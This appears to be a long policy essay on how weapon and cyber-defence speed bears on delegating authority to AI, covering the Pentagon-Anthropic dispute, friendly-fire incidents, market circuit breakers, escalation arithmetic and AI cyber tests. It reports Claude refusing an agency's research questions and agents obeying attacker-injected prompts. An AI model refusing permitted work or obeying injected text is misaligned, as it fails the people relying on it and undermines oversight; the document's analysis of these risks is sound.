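In 2026 the argument from speed became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

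The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made this demand general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth also told the military that month to embrace AI as though the country were at war. His call concerned how quickly the military adopts AI, which is separate from how many seconds a crew has to respond to a missile.

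*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

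The Philadelphia Inquirer dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which changes the time available, although a defence that tried to hit it soon after launch would have only minutes. In a podcast after the talks failed, Michael described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. All these versions come from one side or the other, so it is unclear exactly what Michael asked or how Amodei answered.

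The two sides do agree on a more important point, which is that Anthropic was apparently willing to allow automatic defence in the fastest cases Michael raised. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said the company offered him exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. Pirate Wires adds that, by his account, Anthropic was also open to automation in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, where AI might have to tell a decoy from a warhead.

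Michael rejected the exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. This argument for breadth rests on uncertainty about the future, so it would apply equally to slow weapons. His argument that automatic missile defence is low-risk depends on narrow scope, since the weapon would be in space, aimed at something coming at it. His other example, a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones, has a similarly narrow purpose.

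The Pentagon has better arguments for broad permission than the missile example. Any list of exceptions will have gaps, and a commander who discovers a gap during an attack has no time to negotiate. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave it unsure how it was allowed to use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). AFPI, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, objects to giving a supplier a "private veto over lawful operations".

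A broad contract also leaves the armed forces to decide what each system may do, so it doesn't by itself give any machine permission to fire. They could accept Claude for every lawful use while allowing a particular gun to fire only at incoming missiles. Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, although Michael later said he needed a reliable partner for them.

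Anthropic's case rests mainly on reliability. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but argued that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous ones. The false-engagement example partly supports this argument, because an error rate that is tolerable over an empty sea can be disastrous over a busy region, and a permission for all lawful uses could allow engagements in both areas. But a blanket ban would be too strict, because the same classifier does well in the example when its scope is narrow.

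Current law also sets few fixed limits on scope. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, says that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon can change the directive if it notifies Congress within 30 days, so the range of permitted uses could grow without a new contract. The briefing adds that, as of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

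After Anthropic refused the new terms, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March and began removing Claude from its systems. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the designation "illegal and baseless". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law.

The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the Washington majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18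 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). These rulings concern procurement law and the Constitution, and they don't settle whether a fast enemy makes broad permission necessary.

A military with 90 seconds to stop a missile shouldn't have to telephone a supplier for permission, so speed is a good reason to settle permissions in advance. A contract clause allowing defence against any incoming weapon would do that. The clause could cover weapons that haven't been invented yet and let the military decide what counts as incoming, but it would not cover a machine that chooses buildings to bomb or people to kill. The need to stop a missile within 90 seconds doesn't justify permission for those uses, though the Pentagon may have other sound reasons for wanting it.

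## What happens when a fast system is wrong?

A person who shoots down the wrong aircraft will often find out before firing again, but an automated gun that engages a new target every ten seconds could fire dozens of times before anyone notices the mistake. The damage depends on tempo, persistence and scope together, so a permission that seems modest in each respect can still allow a great deal of harm.

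### Counting unreviewed actions

The number of actions a system can take before a human next checks it is

unreviewed actions = rate of action × time between reviews

unless it runs out of ammunition or matching objects first. A gun that can engage once every 10 seconds, with a review every 10 minutes, can take 60 unreviewed actions. Suppose that 1% of its engagements are wrong and that each mistake is independent of the others. The expected number of wrong engagements between reviews is then 0.6, and the chance of at least one is about 45%.

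If engineers make the gun ten times as fast, it can take 600 unreviewed actions, and on average six of them will be wrong. The owner can bring that number of unreviewed actions back down to 60 without slowing the gun, either by reviewing it every minute or by letting it fire only 60 times before it must wait for a person.

| Rate | Time between reviews | Ammunition cap | Unreviewed actions | Expected wrong, if mistakes are independent | Wrong, if the gun misreads everything |
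|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 seconds | 10 minutes | None | 60 | 0.6 | 60 |
| One per second | 10 minutes | None | 600 | 6 | 600 |
| One per second | 1 minute | None | 60 | 0.6 | 60 |
| One per second | 10 minutes | 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 60 |

The two remedies differ if the firing goes on for long. With a review every minute, the fast gun can still engage 3,600 times in an hour, and a reviewer who never spots the occasional mistake will let 36 mistakes through. A cap stops the gun until a person authorizes more shots. In most real attacks, the targets would run out well before an hour had passed. If 40 missiles arrive, the fast gun engages the same 40 as the slow one and finishes earlier, so the extra tempo adds mistakes only if other objects within reach also match the target profile.

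Software tends to repeat an error whenever the same conditions recur, and repeated errors can do more harm than independent ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something unfamiliar, such as a new type of friendly drone, makes the slow gun misidentify every target. The expected number of wrong engagements is still 0.6, but the gun makes either no mistakes or 60. The chance of five or more is one in 100, compared with about one in 3,000 if the mistakes were independent. Frequent reviews help most with this kind of fault, since a person who sees the first few wrong shots can prevent the rest.

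That assumes the reviewer notices the fault. If each review has a 50% chance of catching it, catching it will take two reviews on average, and the system will fire 120 wrong shots instead of 60. Finding the cause can take even longer. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They were watching the plant the whole time, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms.

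Paul Scharre worked out most of these relationships in his 2016 study of operational risk for CNAS. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. This potential rises with the hazard of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition the weapon carries and its geographic reach. Speed, delay and ammunition appear in the formula above. Hazard and reach belong to scope, which determines how bad each mistake can be and how many things the weapon could mistake for a target.

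Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same flawed sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so the flaw matters only if something else is in its narrow field of view during that time. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can attack only once. A reusable drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The risks differ because the weapons differ in their time in the air, the area they cover and their ammunition, and would still differ if all three reacted equally fast.

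Weapons that run the same software share its flaws. If 100 of the slow guns misread the same drone, they make 6,000 mistakes instead of 60. Scharre contrasts this with human error, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. But people with the same training can share a bad habit, as Patriot crews did.

### The Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) later reviewed the batteries' performance. The batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. They had no general air-defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

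Their intended scope was therefore narrow. In March a battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly failed. According to CNAS, the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted the computer's classification. Allowing only one shot per approval is the strictest possible limit on persistence. The failure was in scope, because an aircraft matched a profile meant for missiles and the operator's approval did not correct the error.

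Commanders then kept the batteries on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its crew brought it to "ready" without realizing that, in auto-fire mode, this would make it fire. The interceptor hit the F/A-18, and more than a decade later Army investigators still didn't know why it had homed in on that aircraft.

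The two aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the invasion, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. The rate per possible sighting of a friendly aircraft was tiny. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board's task force put the possible sightings in the millions. Even with only one million sightings, two mistaken shots would be one in 500,000. A battery could pass a test with several thousand friendly tracks and still be likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft in a war of that size.

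Scharre credits the crews with regaining control quickly after each loss. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have destroyed far more friendly aircraft, since the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred. Nobody can test that claim, but batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. If he is right, human control prevented neither mistake but limited each to one aircraft.

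### Watching a machine that is usually right

The task force found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It thought this would have suited a heavy missile attack. Instead, over 30 days, the crews faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the nine missile engagements had been shared evenly among 60 units, each unit would have had one every 200 days.

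People are bad at this sort of watching. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot losses for the Army, has argued for years, including in CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, that automation turns operators into supervisors without making them good at supervising. He thought the crews had in effect handed control to the machine through "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of all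 the aircraft around them.

A veto therefore protects less than it appears to, because the person holding it may have been watching a quiet screen for hours. Renewal at fixed intervals could suit people better, because each check is short and definite. This is an inference from research on attention, and only trials with real crews could confirm it.

The task force recommended more operator oversight and control. C-RAM, a later system that defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells, automatically creates a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft it tracks. CNAS reports that a person also confirms each target before the gun fires. The software follows the aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person may catch something the software's designers didn't foresee. In a raid too large for a person to confirm each target, only the no-fire sectors would still protect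 friendly aircraft.

### Mistakes at human speed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers decided about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned that the aircraft was a possible threat. That is nearly 15 times as long as the officer in the earlier example had against a fast raid.

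Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing at an ordinary speed. The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and some of them mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship and accelerating. Fogarty attributed these errors to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret what they saw as confirmation of one.

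Rogers took minutes over a decision that covered one aircraft in one engagement, but it still killed far more people than the two Patriot mistakes combined. Having a person approve each shot limits how many wrong shots follow an error, but the harm from each shot depends on what is within range, and the Vincennes was near a civilian air route. An automatic gun with a narrow target profile would probably have ignored the airliner, which was high, still climbing and slower than an anti-ship missile. A system allowed to attack any approaching aircraft it couldn't identify as friendly might have fired earlier than Rogers did.

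The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar error in the Red Sea in December 2024, when they fired at two F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its crew ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

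Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts much of the Navy's investigation. The data link between the ships and aircraft had been down from about six until just after nine that evening, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. People aboard the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the error strongly enough.

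The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. It had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, long enough for ten engagements at two a minute. With a faster weapon and the same confusion, many more aircraft could have been lost before the order came.

| Case | Tempo | Persistence | Intended scope | What failed |
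|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Seconds | One engagement per approval | Missiles attacking the radar | Scope: an aircraft matched, and the operator trusted the match |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic once "ready" | From "ready" until the crew stopped it | Ballistic missiles | Renewal: the crew didn't know it was permitting fire, and the missile track was false |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Nearly four minutes | One decision by the captain | An aircraft thought to be attacking | Scope: the crew misidentified the aircraft |
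| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two shots in about a minute | Almost five minutes before an order to stop | Incoming missiles | Scope, then slow correction |

All four incidents began with a wrong identification, whether the crew had seconds or minutes, so extra time alone is not enough to prevent such mistakes. But these are only the failures, and cases in which people prevent mistakes attract less attention. CNAS recounts how an American airman over Serbia in 1999 was guiding a missile towards a suspected radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the missile into an empty field.

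The largest recent loss, which is harder to classify, occurred in March 2026. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also counts the jets as friendly-fire losses.

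CENTCOM gave no cause, pending an investigation. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites unofficial reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible rather than a missile battery, in which case a pilot presumably chose the targets. Either way, the loss of three jets suggests that an error was repeated before anyone corrected it, but it isn't evidence for or against automatic fire.

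Soldiers can make the same kind of mistake without a missile system. In September 2025 Danish troops fired 43 shots at a supposed drone, and sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes evidence that they were shooting at a passenger plane. The army first said it had fired about ten minutes after the plane passed. It has since accepted that the plane may have been passing while the troops fired, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*. The plane was at 2,800 metres and was unharmed.

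### How stock markets limited fast programs

Programs that trade shares act thousands of times faster than any gun, and regulators publish detailed accounts of how these programs fail. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new software, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Old code on that server came back into use and kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled them.

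According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against Knight, the program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

Human review failed in two ways. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to all eight.

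Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account in which the unwanted positions accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. A working limit would have kept the accident very small without slowing any individual trade. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that required brokers to check orders against financial limits before sending them to an exchange.

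In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start to one investor's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When high-speed traders began passing the contracts among themselves, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds those traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investor's sale took 20 minutes, whereas a previous sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

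At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The halt limited how long the programs could react to one another without a break, but it did not change how fast they could trade before or after it.

But the pause covered only the futures. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any major stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. CNAS reports that more than 1,000 such halts occurred on a single day in August 2015, so the new safeguards didn't end sudden price swings.

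The causes of the crash are also disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and some researchers blame a combination of factors. But the case for halts doesn't depend on knowing who started a crash, because halts work by interrupting it.

Trading limits would transfer to war more easily than halts. A halt needs an exchange with power over every trader, and CNAS points out that war has no referee to call a time-out. A defender that paused by itself during a real attack would be hit. But a firm can set a pre-trade limit on its own program without involving other traders. Similarly, an armed force can cap its own gun at four engagements without its enemy's agreement, although it has to accept that a fifth missile may get through.

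### Can two fast defences escalate against each other?

A cap on one gun limits that gun's mistakes, but critics of autonomous weapons also worry about what happens when one side's machines react to the other's. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes the risk that machines will start or escalate fighting faster than people can stop it. He calls this worst outcome a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash.

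Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) describes a crisis in which two sides place autonomous weapons close together. Each side fears losing its weapons if it waits, so each programs them to respond at once to signs of attack. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a simple fault could then set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can test for this beforehand, because neither will let the other study its software.

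This is a serious objection to the idea that a fast system is safe as long as its scope is narrow. A little arithmetic shows when it applies. Suppose that each shot by side A causes side B's machines to fire *b* shots on average, and each shot by B causes A's machines to fire *a*. After one complete round, a single shot by A has led to

*a* × *b* more shots by A

If that number is below one, the exchange will probably die out, but above one it tends to grow until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out.

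The product of *a* and *b* can exceed one even when both systems are purely defensive. Suppose each system fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each side's interceptors look like incoming missiles to the other. Then *a* and *b* are both 2, and one mistaken shot leads to four in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. If each round takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches 64 shots in half a minute. This can happen even if both sides have narrow target profiles, because everything each side fires matches the other's profile.

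Now suppose only one interceptor in ten matches the other side's profile, because each system ignores anything that isn't about to hit a defended ship. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, and the exchange almost always ends at once. Whether an exchange grows therefore depends largely on the profile and the distance between the forces. The product could probably stay below one for ships far apart, but it might not for two swarms of drones a kilometre apart.

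Speed determines how long people have to interrupt the exchange. If each round took ten minutes instead of ten seconds, an officer could telephone the other side after the first one. In that sense Altmann and Sauer are right that speed is dangerous even when neither side widens its scope. But permission to fire at launchers, ships or airfields would increase the danger, because the machines could then attack targets that had not fired at anything.

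A cap helps here too. If A's machines must wait for a person after four shots, they can't keep triggering B's, and the exchange ends even if B has no cap. This works only if B's machines are reacting to A's shots. If B is really attacking, the cap leaves A exposed, and a commander in the middle of a raid may not know which is happening.

A small exchange of this kind took place in the Iraq war the day after the loss of the Tornado. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, thinking the battery was an enemy one, fired at it and destroyed its radar. CNAS reports that nobody died. Each side's ordinary defensive behaviour looked like an attack to the other, although they were allies and a person had fired the only shot. The exchange ended because the battery did not fire back.

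People can also decline to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five made no sense and reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had minutes to assess the warning, but a system with standing authority to retaliate on a warning would not have required his judgment.

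Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that leaders who fear they would lose a war within minutes of its start have a reason to strike first in a crisis, before any machine has made a mistake. He also sees reasons for restraint, since armies generally dislike weapons they can't rely on to follow orders. The danger he describes comes partly from what leaders believe about each other's speed, so secretly limiting one's own weapons would do little to reduce it.

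Some destabilizing effects have little to do with speed. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* warns that small, stealthy or very low-flying weapons, or swarms of them, could enable a surprise attack that disarms an enemy, including its nuclear forces. That risk comes from how many targets the weapons can reach undetected, so it would remain even if they flew slowly.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, explored these questions in a wargame and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game depicted a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, its allies and China had large numbers of autonomous systems. Human players directed the forces and chose how much autonomy to give their machines. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

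The game is weak evidence about how likely this is. It was a single exploratory exercise with imaginary weapons, and the result could depend on the particular players or on people's judgements of how the machines would behave. Changing a machine's autonomy can also change its tempo and the range of things it may do, which makes it hard to attribute the escalation to speed alone. A better test would run the same crisis many times and change one setting at a time, for example by keeping the machines just as fast but letting them fire only at incoming weapons.

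The players in RAND's game also used their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve. If real governments did the same, a defender might give its weapons more autonomy as a signal to its opponent, even when a person had plenty of time to approve each shot.

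## What does cyber defence show?

Cyber defence is where an enemy's speed should be most likely to force defenders to extend the persistence and scope of what they delegate to AI. A missile takes time to reach a ship, and better-placed radar gives the crew more warning. An intruder on a computer network has almost no distance to cover and can try the next machine as soon as they control the first. Attacks also come at all hours, in peace and war, so defensive software has to stay ready for years.

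### How fast intruders move

The best-known figures come from security vendors, which draw on the incidents they happen to see and have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, and the quickest breakout took 27 seconds. In another case the intruder began stealing data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

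Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even shorter time. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). But the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the 22 seconds mostly reflect a deal made beforehand. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations.

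Other intruders are slow on purpose. Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all the incidents in its 2025 figures, up from 11, largely because of spies and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. A faster automatic response doesn't help until the defender has detected the intruder.

As a rough illustration, suppose software raises an alert one minute after a break-in, an analyst investigates for ten minutes, and the software then cuts off the machine immediately. If several intrusions begin together and each takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine, one analyst can stop two of them but finishes the third investigation two minutes late. In the 27-second case, the intruder reaches a second machine before the alert appears.

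The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack networks on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models exceeded that trend. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, so the trend shows that models can complete bigger tasks, not that they finish them sooner. One of the two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, but the network was small and undefended.

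AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy. In December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also started the models further inside than AISI intended.

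Five hours is plenty of time for a person to approve disconnecting a machine, if somebody has seen the intruder. Real attacks can be faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI has seen criminals use ARTEX, an open-source tool driven by AI models, to get from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. A defender may therefore have hours to defeat the whole attack but only minutes, or less, to stop it from spreading to a second machine.

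Low cost matters as much as speed. At $168 a run, an attacker could try a hundred networks for $16,800. Attacks on several sites at once are the network version of a saturation attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that response teams built for one incident now face such attacks.

### Five automatic responses

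Defenders can automate responses of very different breadth:

| Response | What it affects | Cost of a mistake | Does speed rule out prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | One link, often for minutes | A page or file fails to load | Yes |
| Isolate a machine | One computer, or many in a fast outbreak | Someone can't work; much worse in a hospital or factory | Yes, for most machines |
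| Patch software | Every machine that runs the program | A bad patch breaks them all | Rarely |
| Shut down a service | Everyone who depends on it | Hours or days of disruption | Rarely |
| Act inside someone else's network | Computers that belong to other people | Harm to bystanders, perhaps retaliation | No |

Firewalls already block connections automatically, far more often than any staff could approve each block. A block can also expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, so individual blocks can be short even when the permission to make them lasts for years.

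Isolating a machine means cutting it off from everything except the security team's tools. Only software can do this quickly enough to stop a 27-second breakout. But Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in medical and industrial systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. An owner can let software isolate office laptops immediately but require approval for an operating theatre's computers. An attacker who learned the rule might set off false alarms to make a company disconnect its own staff, which is a good reason to cap how many machines the software may isolate before a person checks.

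The hardest case for a cap is an attack that spreads by itself. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware released by Russian military intelligence, took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. A cap of 50 machines would have limited the damage from a false alarm, but NotPetya would have infected more than 50 within seconds. To stop such an attack, software needs permission to isolate hundreds of machines or cut the links between whole offices. Speed forces the defender to let software act over a wider area here, much as it does when several ships share one missile defence. The action stays inside the defender's own network, though, and a person can reverse it.

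A person usually has time to check a patch before it is installed. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That is long enough to test a patch on a few machines while a firewall blocks the known attack. Skipping the test is dangerous. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its defensive software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. It had been sending such updates to all customers at once so that they could detect new attack methods quickly, and it later began releasing them in stages.

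Human decisions look slowest when a service has to be shut down. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, another security company, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American East Coast, took about that long in May 2021. An employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m., and by 6:10 the company had shut the whole pipeline, its chief executive told Congress. It stayed shut for five days, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. The ransomware was on the company's business computers, so quickly and automatically disconnecting them from the pipeline's controls might have made the wider shutdown unnecessary.

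Much of that hour can be spent finding someone who is allowed to decide. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, recommends naming in advance the people authorized to contain attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further. It lists "approval chains that still require human sign-off" among the hardest gaps in defence, and wants organizations to choose which of these decisions to delegate to software. Roth would rather remove services, old passwords and connections that nobody needs, so that attackers can reach less. Like an airborne radar, this gives people more time without giving the machine more authority.

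Striking back at an attacker's server adds little immediate protection, since blocking the connection stops that server from reaching the defender. It also risks hitting the wrong party. In a 2014 interview with *Wired*, Edward Snowden described MonsterMind, a program he said the US National Security Agency was developing to detect foreign attacks and automatically retaliate. He objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the program might then attack a Russian hospital. The agency has not confirmed his account.

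The argument for striking back is better when one server controls attacks on thousands of victims, many of whom can't block it themselves, because disabling the server would protect them all. But this argument depends on the number of victims rather than the speed of the attack, and police operations against such servers usually follow weeks of preparation and a court order.

AI attackers also strengthen the case for giving defensive software broader goals. In Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, so a list of prepared responses might not cover what they did next. The NCSC envisages defensive agents that counter threats in real time. Such an agent might need an instruction as broad as "find out what this intruder is doing and stop it".

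However, an agent can investigate widely without having permission to act widely. It could read logs from the whole network while being able only to block connections and isolate machines. One reason to limit its actions is that an agent that reads text written by an attacker may obey it. According to CrowdStrike, attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. CISA finds that the new AI-driven tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. If so, the familiar narrow responses should still work when they are fast enough, although Zero Energy suggests this could change.

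### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested machine-speed defence in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems each ran copies of the same unfamiliar programs. Over more than 90 short rounds, the systems had to find flaws in the programs, repair their own copies and prove that they could break into their rivals' copies without human help.

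DARPA set the limits before the contest began. The programs ran on an isolated network, under a stripped-down operating system made for the contest, and a referee delivered every attack. Each machine could work as fast as its designers could make it, but only on the listed programs and only until the contest ended.

The scoring discouraged hasty repairs. For each program in each round, a team scored

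score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score had a maximum of 100 and fell if the program stopped working properly or slowed down. The security score was 2 if no rival had broken in and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the team could break into. Installing a repaired program took it offline for one round.

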